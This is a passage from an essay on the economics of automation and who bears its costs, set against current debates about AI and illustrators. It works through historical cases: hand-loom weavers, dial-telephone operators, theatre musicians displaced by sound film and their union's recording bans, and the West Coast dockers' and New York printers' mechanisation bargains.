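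Employers also choose how closely to monitor workers. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, an app that gives cleaners advice and step-by-step guidance, with Amazon Flex, which hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two apps use much the same technology but were built with different intentions. The comparison fits Marx's distinction between a machine and the way an employer uses it. On this point, the disagreement with the distributional claim is narrower than it looks. Cash transfers would not give a closely monitored driver more freedom at work, but changing who controls the app might.

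The more serious disagreement is about timing. If machines replace or control workers first, workers may lose the power to demand their share afterwards. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that British workers gained little from early industrial machinery partly because they could not bargain collectively and because fewer than one in ten men could vote before 1832. Korinek and Stiglitz similarly worry that, just as the Industrial Revolution eventually made labour valuable and shifted politics in workers' favour, technology that makes labour less valuable could shift politics against them. This is a good reason not to rely on promises to share the gains later, but it isn't decisive, because pensioners cannot strike and yet in many democracies have protected their incomes quite well by voting.

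In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the case for steering technology rests on a confused definition. Acemoglu and colleagues want technology that expands what workers can do and also makes their expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that lets more people do a job makes it less scarce. Gans points out that education does the same thing. People who could read did very well when few others could, yet nobody calls universal literacy bad for workers. He also thinks a tool's effects are too hard to predict, and that the case for intervention has to start from a specific cost that the market leaves out, as it does with pollution. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, likewise argues that policymakers can't plan the millions of business decisions that shape a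 technology's effects on jobs.

Gans is right that the definition makes a lot of useful technology look suspect, including tools that would let more people illustrate. His demand for a specific unpriced cost seems easier to meet, because an employer who replaces well-paid workers with a barely cheaper machine ignores a real cost, the income those workers can't earn elsewhere. That argument could justify removing tax breaks that favour machines over people, but it gives officials much less help in deciding which image tool to fund.

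Steering also looks less promising for illustrators than for electricians or teachers. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI will often work better as a helper than as a replacement, because a replacement has to be right almost every time. Nobody would accept a robotic surgeon that failed mid-operation, for example. But a client who dislikes an AI picture can simply ask for another. Acemoglu and colleagues list illustrating, animating and writing among the tasks that AI seems likely to automate, and none of their five examples of good tools comes from the arts. Their proposals do include a stronger voice for workers and legal protection for workers' expertise, which Gans takes to mean stronger copyright. A designer employed by a studio might use that voice to keep the interesting part of the job, but a freelancer who has lost clients has no employer to negotiate with.

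## Measured history: hand-loom weavers and telephone operators

The illustrators in the example end up anywhere from 60% poorer to 60% richer, depending on how many more pictures people buy. For a few older trades, economists can measure what happened to the workers. In most of these trades, machines took over only part of the work, because automation very rarely removes a whole occupation.

Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010. Only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. Another 32, such as boarding-house keeper, ended because people stopped wanting the service, and five, such as telegraph operator, because the technology became obsolete, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*.

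Bessen points out that when machines take over only some of a job's tasks, employment can rise if demand grows enough. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose. Work can also move to another occupation, as it did when desktop publishing arrived in the 1980s and graphic designers began to do typesetters' work.

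Bessen's count tracks occupations, though, so an occupation stays on the list even if most of its members lose their livelihoods and others take their place. The growth in weaving jobs did little for the hand-loom weavers, who made up almost the whole trade when the century began. The count also stops in 2010, well before generative AI, and Bessen acknowledged that new AI systems might eventually automate whole jobs.

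### The hand-loom weavers

Hand-loom weavers prospered at first because machines made yarn cheap. In the early 1700s it took more than 50,000 hours of work to spin 100 pounds of cotton into yarn, and by about 1795 machines had cut this to 300, according to Acemoglu and Johnson. No machine could yet weave the yarn profitably, so manufacturers sent it to weavers' cottages and paid for the cloth by the piece. Former spinners took up weaving, which was easy to learn, and at the boom's peak a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week.

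Then pay collapsed, while the number of weavers kept growing. These are Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, with pay in the money of the time (12 pence to the shilling):

| | Hand-loom weavers | Weekly pay | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 20 shillings | hardly any |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 8 shillings 3 pence | 14,150 |
| Early 1830s | 200,000 to 250,000 | 6 shillings 3 pence (1830) | at least 100,000 (1833) |

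The weavers' real pay had more than halved by 1820. A parliamentary committee calculated that a week's pay bought 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, and 103 pounds in 1818–25. The weavers who gave evidence wanted help and had reason to exaggerate, but accounts from people with little sympathy for them agree.

The number of hand-loom weavers rose by 56,000 between 1806 and 1820, so job counts alone would not have shown the harm, which was all in their pay. Most weavers stayed in the trade and accepted less, like the illustrators in the earlier example who undercut one another.

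### How much of the fall was due to the power loom

The dates only partly fit the common view that the power loom was wholly to blame. Weekly pay fell by 165 pence between 1806 and 1830, and 141 pence of that fall, about 85%, had happened by 1820. According to the figures in Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016), a power loom at that time wove about as fast as a good hand weaver but ran for longer hours. All 14,150 power looms could therefore do the work of perhaps 20,000 to 25,000 full-time hand weavers, roughly a tenth of the trade. In 1827 the Select Committee on Emigration's *The Plight of the Handloom Weavers and the state of Industry* still described the change to power looms as "in gradual but certain progress".

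Politicians at the time had other explanations. In an 1808 debate, Davies Giddy said high wages had drawn too many people into weaving, and Sir Robert Peel blamed the closing of foreign markets. Both explanations are plausible, and by 1820 30% more weavers were competing for orders than in 1806. But the pay of a typical weaving family in Lancashire halved between 1814 and 1819, just as power looms were multiplying. A fairly small number of machines can push down the price for everyone if buyers don't care who wove the cloth, so power looms may have done more harm than one would expect from their number.

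Allen puts the collapse later, mostly in the 1820s, when power looms were improving quickly. That timing would make power looms a larger cause. His date may be later partly because he calculates the earnings of a good full-time weaver making a standard cloth, and poorer weavers may have fallen behind sooner.

Allen's main conclusion is that the weavers' high pay brought about the power loom. The loom William Horrocks patented in 1803 was slow, and it made a normal profit only because hand weaving cost so much. Allen calculates that if weavers had earned no more than building labourers, a power loom would have needed to run nearly twice as fast to be worth installing. No loom was that fast until 1822. In Ulster, where linen weavers worked for about a shilling a day, manufacturers kept their hand looms until the Famine of the 1840s made labour scarce.

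Acemoglu and Johnson focus more on why the gains never reached the workers. Power looms created few new tasks, and machines already did most of the spinning, so displaced weavers had no obvious alternative work. Workers also had no power to demand a share of the gains. Acemoglu and Johnson think this history changed Ricardo's mind about machinery.

By 1820 cotton factories paid about 10 shillings a week, more than hand weaving did, yet most hand weavers kept working at home. Few factory jobs were open to them, since factory weaving employed only 11,000 people. But the historian E. P. Thompson, whom Acemoglu and Johnson draw on, thought weavers resisted the factory because working there meant giving up their independence. If he is right, some of them turned down better pay to keep control of their working day, which is slight evidence that displaced people lose more than income.

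### What the weavers asked for

In May 1808 an MP named Rose proposed a bill to set a minimum price for each quantity of weaving in the places where weavers had petitioned for one. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates, he said that the weavers' employers agreed but that he was not convinced himself. Peel doubted that many employers agreed, though a witness quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*, a history of the period, said that very few manufacturers in Blackburn objected. The Chancellor of the Exchequer argued that employers would keep only the best workmen, and Rose withdrew the proposal the same day. When weavers in Lancashire petitioned again in 1809, Giddy opposed a legal minimum as "the most ruinous principle" a country could adopt.

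Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c* records that a committee considered several other remedies in 1811. It rejected limits on the number of workers in a trade because they would trap people there when work ran out. It also rejected limits on machinery, because the same reasons would once have counted against the loom. It most firmly opposed giving the weavers public money, which it thought would be "utterly inefficacious as to every good purpose" and would raise expectations that nobody could meet. According to a speech in Hansard, 25,400 people in and around Manchester had already received poor relief from their parishes that year.

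The politicians' objection to a minimum wage had some merit. If Allen is right, keeping hand weaving expensive would have made power looms profitable sooner. But the objection doesn't apply to public money, which would not have changed the price of cloth. The committee turned down the remedy closest to compensation, so we can't learn from the weavers' history whether compensation would have worked.

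Few weavers could influence these decisions, since most had no vote and none could legally bargain collectively. In August 1819, after two years of protests by weavers over their pay, perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. The authorities broke up the meeting by force, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

### The telephone operators

Researchers can measure the telephone operators' losses much more precisely. In 1920 an operator, usually a young white woman, connected most local calls in America by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T, which dominated the industry and employed more women than any other American company, installed mechanical exchanges in more than half of the network, and callers there began to dial numbers themselves.

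*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched to dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, switched in 1939. If young women in Lawrence had more trouble finding work in 1930 than young women in Lowell, dial telephones would be a likely reason. Feigenbaum and Gross dated each switch from company records and old newspapers, then followed about 2,850 smaller cities through the censuses from 1910 to 1940. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched.

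Feigenbaum and Gross also followed individual operators by finding the same women in two censuses ten years apart. Most women changed their surname when they married, so the researchers relied on family trees that users had built on a genealogy website. They traced about 27,000 operators this way and compared them with operators in cities that had not switched, and with working women of a similar age and background in the same neighbourhood.

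After a city switched to automatic telephone exchanges, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. This removed about 2% of the jobs held by young, white, American-born women. Turnover among operators was high, so the loss may have closed off a first job for as many as 10% to 15% of the women in some age groups.

Yet young women who came of age after the switch were as likely to have work as those who came of age before it. More of them became typists and secretaries, at about the same pay as operators, and more worked in restaurants, usually for less. Those aged 16 to 20 worked in occupations that paid about 2% less on average. Feigenbaum and Gross found no general fall in young women's wages, but their data were too limited to rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

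The women who were already operators did worse. Ten years after the first census, those whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, about a third below the usual rate. Among those who had been over 25, the share with any job was about 7 points lower. Operators who stayed in work were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation. In an earlier version of the paper, Feigenbaum and Gross contrast this with Bessen's more hopeful examples and conclude that automation is "not entirely benign" for the people whose work it takes over.

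A US government survey from the time is consistent with this. It followed 78 operators who had lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, the telephone company had rehired 18, and 33 had found work elsewhere, many after a spell of unemployment and at lower wages. The other 27 had neither been rehired nor found other work. Telephone companies had asked local businesses to help the women find work.

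The best explanation Feigenbaum and Gross found for why the next generation did so well is that employers created new uses for young women's work, as in the reinstatement effect. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had never employed a secretary before. One new job title of the period was medical stenographer, someone who took notes for doctors. Cheaper telephone service does not explain the result, because AT&T usually raised its charges after a switch. But where the Great Depression hit hardest, employment among young women fell after the switch.

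### Comparing the two

Machines removed most of the work in both trades, and the people already doing it lost out, weavers far more than operators. By 1820 weavers' real pay had fallen to about a quarter of its level in the best years, while operators who stayed in work were in occupations that paid about 5% less than those of operators elsewhere. Young women who would have become operators mostly found other jobs, but weavers' children in Britain had far fewer other jobs to move into.

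The very different harm that similar machines did to the weavers and the operators does not support the distributional claim, because it did not come from how the gains were shared. The operators did not get much of a share either. Company-run unions had replaced their independent ones by the early 1920s, and AT&T kept its savings. The next generation benefited instead from other employers wanting to hire them.

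The operator study contains a cleaner comparison. AT&T installed the same kind of machine in cities that the Depression hit hard and in cities that it hit less, and young women's employment fell only in the first group. This is good evidence that the amount of harm depends on more than the machine. But the two groups of cities differed in demand for workers, not in who received AT&T's gains. A government's failure to support demand in a slump could be called a failure of social organisation, but the distributional claim is about who receives the gains from automation.

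We can't tell how much a vote or a union would have helped the weavers. They lacked both, but they also lived when no other industry was growing fast enough to take them in, and there were far more of them relative to the jobs available. Up to 40% of telephone operators left each year anyway, so many lost a job they would soon have given up, whereas weaving was often a whole family's living. Theatre musicians are a better test of what bargaining can do, because they had a strong union when they lost work to recorded sound, around the same time as the operators were losing theirs.

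The two cases also don't show whether money would have been enough. AT&T could easily have compensated the operators it no longer needed, because it knew all their names. The census recorded the women's occupations ten years later, but not whether they missed working as operators.

Established illustrators are probably closer to the older operators, who had made a career of the job and lost the most. How younger people who would have become illustrators fare depends on whether other work is growing, and the operators' experience may be too hopeful a guide. Dial telephones affected a small share of all jobs and did not automate typing, so a young woman in Lawrence could become a typist instead. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that AI could affect many more jobs.

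## Theatre musicians and recorded sound, 1926 to the present

American cinemas hired musicians to accompany silent films. Some employed an organist, and the grandest employed orchestras of almost symphonic size. Films increased the number of theatre musicians tenfold, to about 22,000 in 1926, according to Leiter's *The Musicians and Petrillo* (1953), a history of their union. That union, the American Federation of Musicians, controlled professional music so completely that a musician outside it could rarely make a living, whereas the weavers and the telephone operators had no union with comparable control.

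In 1926 Warner Brothers introduced Vitaphone, which played a disc of music in time with the film. A band of 15 at $60 a week each cost a cinema $46,800 a year, not counting the conductor. Sound equipment cost $9,000 for a cinema of around 1,000 seats and up to $15,000 for the largest, so a big cinema that stopped paying a band could recover the price in about four months. Union contracts delayed the change, since some had years to run and the owners had to wait or buy them out. In 1929 more than 19,000 musicians still worked in theatres. A year later there were fewer than 14,000, and by 1934 about 4,100.

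Musicians who kept their jobs also kept their pay. The theatres' total wage bill fell from almost $1 million a week in 1929 to under $700,000 in 1930, but average pay was roughly $50 per musician in both years. Most weavers, by contrast, had kept their work at lower pay. The musicians' union set a minimum wage, and theatre owners cut jobs instead. Accepting less would probably not have saved the jobs, because even at half pay a theatre's band would have cost more in one year than the sound equipment did.

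The film studios created about 200 new jobs, at $500 a week, for the best players. Hundreds of other musicians travelled to Los Angeles hoping for one, and many had to borrow money to get home. Symphony orchestras had struggled to hire good players away from theatres in 1926, but in 1929 they had 20 applicants for every vacancy.

The Great Depression makes it hard to say how much of the musicians' later hardship came from sound film. In Britain, where 4,478 musicians had registered as unemployed in June 1931, the Minister of Labour told Parliament that she had no information on the question, according to Hansard. The Depression can't explain why American pit musicians lost their jobs, because weekly cinema attendance rose from 50 million in 1926 to 90 million in 1930, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in Allegro, the magazine of the union's New York branch. The Depression mattered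 more afterwards, when it closed off other work that the musicians might have found.

Sound also helped some workers in the rest of the industry and hurt others. Projectionists benefited, according to the film history *Labor Troubles*, while *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?* (Hanssen, 2020) found that sound ended the careers of many actors, both stars and minor ones.

The cinemas could have afforded to share some of their savings, but how much the musicians got depended on what they could make the owners pay. A large cinema that bought the most expensive equipment and paid all 15 players half their wages for a year would have come out about $8,400 ahead, before running costs. From the second year, it would have saved nearly the whole wage bill. Even without counting any gain to the audience, this change comes much closer to passing the compensation test than the barely cheaper machine in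 the earlier example.

### Strikes, robots and shared jobs

At first, theatre musicians could win small payments from owners. In 1927 musicians in St. Louis struck twice and won seven weeks at full pay, though they played nothing because the films already had sound. Owners of some other theatres paid orchestras to play for 90 seconds between shows. Strikes spread in 1928, and Variety (1928) reported in September that 750 musicians had walked out in Chicago, affecting about 200 theatres. The strikes did not stop the layoffs, because cinemas with sound equipment could operate without musicians. By 1931 the union's president, Joseph Weber, admitted that the union could no longer close a single theatre.

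The St. Louis branch wanted to go further and have musicians refuse to record at all. Weber said a union could do itself no greater harm than to "set its face against progress". He also worried that the studios would offer yearly salaries to good players who left the union. The conventions of 1928 and 1929 backed him, and the union spent its money on persuasion instead.

The American Federation of Musicians bought space in 798 newspapers and 24 magazines for advertisements that showed a robot plucking a harp, feeding instruments into a meat grinder, or courting an unwilling muse. The text was mostly about art, with little about jobs. Smithsonian magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots* quotes the union's president, Joseph Weber, writing in 1931, "We are not opposing industrial progress." More than three million readers joined the Music Defense League by mailing in a coupon.

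Leiter thinks the campaign slowed the losses a little, but the evidence is thin. He cites a New York newspaper that asked six people, five of whom wanted the orchestras back. The coupon was free to sign, and signers could still buy tickets to films without orchestras, as the attendance figures suggest many did. Ticket sales are therefore probably a better guide than the coupons to whether readers will pay extra for human illustration.

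The campaign cost nearly $1 million over two years. According to Time's *Music*, Weber put the number of jobless musicians at 10,000 when the campaign began. The same money would have given each of them about $100, or two weeks' pay.

Sharing out the remaining work went no better. At the government's request, theatres replaced each musician in a steady job with an unemployed one every fourth week. The scheme was never meant to increase theatres' spending on musicians, so it could only spread the same wages over more people. Employers complained that the substitutes spoiled well-rehearsed orchestras, and the musicians with jobs disliked losing a quarter of their work. The union and the government abandoned the scheme in 1934.

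Federal relief reached far more people. At its peak, the Work Projects Administration, the New Deal agency that gave jobs to the unemployed, employed over 12,000 union members. That is about two-thirds of the number of theatre jobs lost, though many of these musicians had probably never worked in a theatre. The union wanted them paid to play rather than do unrelated work, and had to argue this with officials who doubted that music counted as relief. It then fought cuts through the later 1930s.

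New York's branch tried once more in 1936. Close to 5,000 musicians, actors and supporters came to a mass meeting, pickets marched outside cinemas through the winter, and 200 members staged a sit-in at the RKO Palace. The branch itself made the distributional argument in a letter to the *New York Times*, denying that it was fighting recorded music and writing that its members had been "displaced not by machine but by the elimination of orchestras" for the sake of profit. The national union refused to support the campaign, and the branch called it off in July 1937, having gained nothing.

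### Paying musicians to stand by

Radio stations were a better target, since the networks still needed live musicians for many programmes. In 1937 Weber threatened a national radio strike, and the networks and their affiliated stations, which were spending $3.5 million a year on musicians, agreed to spend $2 million more. Then the Department of Justice advised that such agreements were illegal, and nobody renewed them when they expired in 1940.

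The union also insisted on standbys. A station that broadcast amateurs, non-union players or a military band had to hire union musicians as well, even if they had nothing to play, or pay a fee. When a navy band performed at a naval training station's graduation in 1942, a union band stood by. Some programmes stopped using amateurs.

By then the union had a new president, James Caesar Petrillo, a former trumpeter from Chicago. In 1942 he had NBC drop its summer concerts by the children's orchestra at a music camp in Interlochen, Michigan, arguing that every hour of amateur music took an hour from professionals. Leiter doubts that this won professionals any work, since NBC filled the time with its own studio orchestra. The public was furious on behalf of the 160 children, and in 1946 Congress passed the Lea Act, which made it a crime to force a broadcaster to hire more people than it needed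 or to pay for work that nobody did.

Petrillo challenged the law by demanding that a small Chicago station hire three more musicians. When it refused, he called the three it already employed out on strike. Government lawyers told the court that the switchboard operator and another woman in the office had done the strikers' work ever since. A judge acquitted him, but the union stopped collecting standby fees from radio, and stations employed substantially fewer staff musicians over the following years. In 1949 only 501 of more than 2,100 licensed stations employed musicians year-round.

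Standby hiring brought musicians some money from the businesses that were replacing them. But because it visibly paid them to be idle, almost anyone could be persuaded to oppose it.

### Petrillo's argument

Petrillo had never cared much for Weber's robots. As early as 1929 he was arguing that musicians differed from other workers who lost their jobs to machines, because they made the machine themselves. "The iceman didn't create the refrigerator," he said in a speech quoted in *The Silence Was Deafening* (Mars, 2016). But a musician, he argued, played for a recording, and soon afterwards the radio station told him that it had all his work on records and no longer needed him. Petrillo concluded that musicians had a right to protect themselves by refusing to record or by demanding something in return.

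This is a sound account of the musicians' power. Weavers could not stop anyone from building power looms, but no one could make a new record of a band without a band. It is less convincing as an account of what anyone is owed, because it assumes that the musicians who made the recordings were the ones who lost their jobs to them. In the cinemas these were mostly different people. Weber complained in one of his advertisements that 300 musicians in Hollywood supplied the music for thousands of theatres. Those 300 were very well paid for making the recordings. The thousands who lost their jobs had no part in making them, so a claim on their behalf needs some other basis, such as the size of their loss or of the cinemas' savings.

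An illustrator whose pictures helped train an image generator could make Petrillo's argument more strongly than most theatre musicians could, since she may both have been copied and have lost work. But she has less power than he had, because the company already has her pictures.

### The recording ban of 1942 to 1944

By 1940 courts had ruled that a musician's rights in a recording ended when the record was sold, so nobody could stop a radio station from playing it. Petrillo therefore banned union members from making records, except for the government and the armed forces, starting on 1 August 1942. He told a Senate committee the following January that he was willing to negotiate, and in February he asked the record companies for a fee on each record, to be spent on unemployed musicians. They refused to support people they had never employed.

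In a Gallup poll, 73% of the public wanted the government to take legal action to stop Petrillo. The record companies had stockpiled recordings before the ban. During it, they reissued old recordings and recorded singers with other singers humming in place of the band, until Petrillo warned the singers to stop. The companies could not have pressed many more records anyway, because the war had cut the supply of shellac, which records were made of.

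Competition ended the record companies' resistance. Decca, which had less in stock than its larger rivals, signed in September 1943 and was soon recording almost all the new songs. Columbia and RCA Victor held out with the support of the National War Labor Board, which ordered the musicians back to work. President Roosevelt asked Petrillo to comply, but he declined. The two companies were losing ground to Decca, however, and the violinist Jascha Heifetz had already ended his exclusive contract with RCA Victor so that he could record for Decca too. They gave in in November 1944.

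The historian James Kraft also judges the ban a success, according to *A New Sound of Music*, H-Soz-Kult's review of his book. It succeeded where the theatre strikes had failed because the record companies still needed musicians for every new song and could not trust one another to hold out. But musicians who lived by recording lost more than two years of that income. Mars and University of Maryland Libraries' *The Recording Ban of 1942* both attribute the decline of big bands and the rise of singers to stardom partly to the ban, although swing might have faded without it.

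### Who paid and who received

About 600 companies eventually signed the agreements. They paid a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record, rising to five cents on a two-dollar one, and 2.5% of the price of more expensive records. On the cheapest records, the payment was less than 1% of the price. Companies that leased recordings to radio stations paid 3% of what they earned from the leases.

The cinemas paid nothing. Radio stations were hardly affected, because they bought only about 1% of records and record prices did not rise. About 80% of records went to people's homes, where they had displaced few musicians, if any. The businesses that had saved most by dismissing musicians contributed least, because Petrillo could collect only from companies that still needed his union's members.

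Between 1943 and 1947 the fund took in just over $4.5 million, which the union spent on free concerts. When the union first divided the money among its branches, in February 1947, each received $10.43 per member in good standing, except that the three largest received $2 for each member beyond their first 5,000. If one of those three had 20,000 members, it would have received an average of about $4.11 per member.

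Under this rule, a branch's share did not depend on how much work its members had lost. Of the union's 216,000 members in 1947, only about 32,400 lived entirely from music, and more than 86,000 no longer played, because there was no work or because they had found other interests. A branch of shopkeepers who no longer played received as much per member as a branch of unemployed professionals. Nearly 20 years had also passed since theatres dismissed their pit musicians, so many of those musicians must have left the union.

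The money paid for nearly 19,000 performances in veterans' hospitals, schools and other places. Teenage dances were the most common. Musicians filled more than 450,000 single engagements, at about $10 each. If Mars is right that 45,000 people shared them, each earned about $100 on average over three years. The whole fund was less than theatres had paid musicians every five weeks in 1929. Some members complained that their branches gave the work to favourites, or to people who already had jobs. Leiter thinks many of these complaints came from malcontents, but he reports that the national union had to approve every programme, which suggests that the union did not entirely trust the branches either.

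Because the fund paid for performances, it gave musicians an audience as well as money, which a cheque would not have done. Public commissions might do something similar for an illustrator who has lost her clients. A hospital ward that would otherwise have had no band is also a better customer than a magazine editor who knows a machine would do as well. But the fund's performances were occasional and paid $10 an evening, so musicians could enjoy them but could not treat them as a job.

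### The second ban and the revolt of the recording musicians

Congress objected to a union collecting money from employers and spending it as it chose. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 allowed such funds only if employers had an equal say in them and the money benefited only the contributing companies' own employees. The recording agreements expired at the end of that year, Petrillo would not change the fund's basic terms, and on 1 January 1948 the musicians stopped recording again.

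This time the large companies had stockpiled enough recordings to last for years, and would have lost money if the ban had ended at once. Foreign and bootleg records filled some of the gaps. In December both sides accepted a compromise, the Music Performance Trust Fund. The companies would pay it between 1% and 2.5% of the price of each record. An independent trustee, appointed by the companies with the union's approval, would spend the money on free public concerts, which musicians outside the union could also play in. The union lost control of the money but kept nearly everything else it wanted. Because the fund officially existed for the public's benefit, the rule about the companies' own employees did not apply.

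By the 1950s the fund's angriest opponents were musicians. This account comes mainly from Allegro's *Another Take on James Petrillo* (2016), by the session player Jay Berliner, who calls Petrillo the recording musicians' enemy, so it needs some caution. Recording musicians had given up work during two recording bans, but the royalties they won went to other people. In 1955 the union also redirected the $25 that each film musician was due when a film was sold to television. That year $2,080,000 went to 179,000 beneficiaries, an average of $11.60 each. Berliner says most of them earned their living outside music. Many in the big-city branches suspected that the money bought Petrillo votes in small towns.

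Television producers had to pay 5% of a show's budget into the fund before they could hire musicians. By 1955, Berliner writes, 80% of the shows covered were using recorded music from overseas. If so, a charge meant to help musicians had reduced their work, because producers could avoid it by using recordings instead.

A group of Los Angeles players led by the trumpeter Cecil Read filed four lawsuits and founded a rival union, the Musicians Guild of America, which in 1958 won the right to bargain for television musicians. Petrillo's successor made peace with the Guild in 1961. Half of the money due to the fund would now go to the musicians who had played on the records, and the union set up a pension plan for musicians in casual work. The lawsuits ended in a settlement of $3.5 million.

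The recording musicians had a reasonable claim to the money because they had made the records, and so did the musicians who had lost their livelihoods to those records. But the union tried to compensate the displaced musicians with money that the recording musicians regarded as their own wages, and $11.60 a year was too little to make up for a lost career. Petrillo would have had a much easier time if the cinemas and radio stations had been paying. The union never pushed hard for a copyright law that would have charged stations for playing records, partly because its recording members might have resented handing over the proceeds.

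### What remains of the fund

The Music Performance Trust Fund still pays for free performances. In the year to April 2025 it funded 4,728 of them, over 1,200 in centres for older people, and gave about $4.57 million in grants, according to its *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025). Its income depends on sales, streaming and some licensing, and three companies provide about 97% of what the record industry pays in. The fund says it has distributed about $630 million since 1948, an average of around $8 million a year, which is well above what it gives now even before allowing for inflation.

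Much larger sums now go to the people who appear on recordings. American law has since given performers a royalty when certain digital services play their records, and SoundExchange, which collects it, distributed nearly $1 billion in 2025 to performers and the owners of recordings. A separate fund for session musicians and backing singers paid out over $70 million in a single distribution in 2021, according to BroadwayWorld's *AFM SAG AFTA Fund Makes A Record breaking Distribution Of 70M* (2021). Recording musicians have won far more than the musicians whom records replaced. Hardly anyone who lost a job in a cinema pit can still be alive, so the free concerts now employ musicians who never held such jobs.

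## Bargained settlements: dockers, printers and Hollywood

The musicians' union never got much from the cinemas and radio stations that had saved the most by dismissing musicians. In 1960, dockers on the West Coast of the United States did get money from the companies that were about to need fewer of them. The dockers could offer to give up their old work rules, which kept employers from gaining much from new machines.

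### The dockers sell their work rules

The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union had controlled much of the work in West Coast ports since the 1930s. Under its rules, no sling load could weigh more than 2,100 pounds. According to Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, eight men were assigned to the hold, and often four of them drank coffee and played cards while the other four worked. Dockers also unstacked and restacked cargo that had arrived already stacked on pallets.

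By 1957 the union's leaders, headed by the Marxist Harry Bridges, thought that machines were coming anyway. Trucks and railways were already taking coastal cargo away from the ports (Keesling 1979, *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*). So the leaders decided to treat the rules as the dockers' property and let employers buy them out.

The Pacific Maritime Association bargained for the employers, and its *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) gave them the right to "change methods of work" and "utilize labor-saving devices". They no longer had to hire men they didn't need, and the minimum number in the hold fell to four, with extra men for cargo that dockers moved by hand. The 2,100-pound limit still applied only where the work was done as before.

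In return, the employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to $1.5 million they had already set aside, making $29 million in all. Each year, $3 million went towards early retirement, death benefits and similar payments, and $2 million towards guaranteed earnings. A docker with 25 years' service could retire at 65 with a bonus of about $7,900, or at 62 if he took the money in monthly instalments. Those who kept working were guaranteed about 35 hours' pay a week, but only if the new methods cut their hours, not if trade slumped. Employers could also hold back up to $13,650 for each day of a strike that broke the agreement.

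Keesling cites an estimate that employers gained $120 million, while Carlsson puts their savings at about $200 million. If the $120 million is net of their payments into the dockers' fund, the fund received just under a fifth of the total gain. On Carlsson's figures, it received about a seventh.

Employers were slow to buy machines, and many made the loads heavier instead. Dockers called these "Bridges loads". In 1963 Bridges demanded that the companies mechanise faster, and in 1965 an arbitrator ordered them to provide more forklifts and winches, according to Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023).

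The earnings guarantee was not needed at first, because trade boomed, partly due to the Vietnam War, and average hours never fell below the guaranteed level. By 1966 about $13 million was left over, and 8,726 men received $1,223 each. The 1960 agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well a guarantee works when jobs are disappearing. The 1966 contract dropped the guarantee and raised the retirement bonus to $13,000. Containers then cut the work sharply, and in 1971 the dockers began a strike that closed the ports for 134 days in total. They won a new guarantee of 36 hours' pay a week, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974). A charge of a dollar a ton on containers packed by outsiders was meant to help fund it, but a federal judge ruled the charge illegal.

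The occupation shrank slowly. By Keesling's figures, the tonnage West Coast dockers handled nearly tripled between 1960 and 1977, while the hours they worked halved. The number of registered dockers fell by only about a tenth in the first ten years.

Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director until 1967, helped to negotiate the agreement and later wrote a book about it. In 1979, as quoted in Air Freight News, he said the dockers had accepted the machines partly because they made the work easier. He added that nobody had been laid off and that the men enjoyed "a unique degree of lifetime security". Fully registered men earned an average of $16,410 in 1977, up from $8,626 in 1970, a rise well ahead of inflation.

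Fairley's verdict fits the fully registered men, known as A men. In 1959 the San Francisco waterfront also took on 743 "B men", about 60% of them young and black, according to *Automation and San Francisco Class "B" Longshoremen* (Lim, 2015). They got the jobs that A men left, mostly deep in the hold, where the heavier loads did the most harm. They paid union dues but had no vote. The fund covered only "present fully registered" men, so B men received nothing from it, and neither did those promoted after 1960, according to *B Men and Automation* (Weir, 1967). Eighty-two B men lost their registration in 1963 and spent 18 years trying to clear their names.

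The A men and B men worked with the same machines on the same docks, but only the A men had a settlement, so comparing them comes fairly close to testing the distributional claim. The A men did well and the B men did badly, which supports the claim. The test is imperfect because the A men would have had first pick of jobs even without the machines, and the B men complained as much about heavy loads and having no vote as about lost work.

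Some of the A men objected too. More than a third of voters opposed the 1960 agreement, and 42% opposed its renewal in 1966. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a docker, said that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money" what earlier dockers had handed on. *Mechanizing the Waterfront* (2024), a history of the agreements, concludes that they divided the union, often by generation, and that the 1971 strike did little to settle who controlled the machines.

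The employers and the union have kept renewing this kind of bargain. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract*, the union accepted automated terminals in 2008 in return for better benefits, and the pay guarantee continues. Journal of Commerce (2026) reports that the union has since become more hostile to automation and that the current contract expires in July 2028.

### Jobs for life in the composing room

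New York's newspaper printers could refuse a new machine altogether. They set type on Linotype machines, which cast each line in hot metal, and their branch of the International Typographical Union, known as Big Six, ran the rooms where they worked and counted even the foremen as members. After a 114-day strike and lockout in 1962 and 1963, the publishers accepted strict limits on the use of punched tape to run the Linotypes, a ban on layoffs caused by the tape, and a share of the savings for the printers, according to Freeman in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*.

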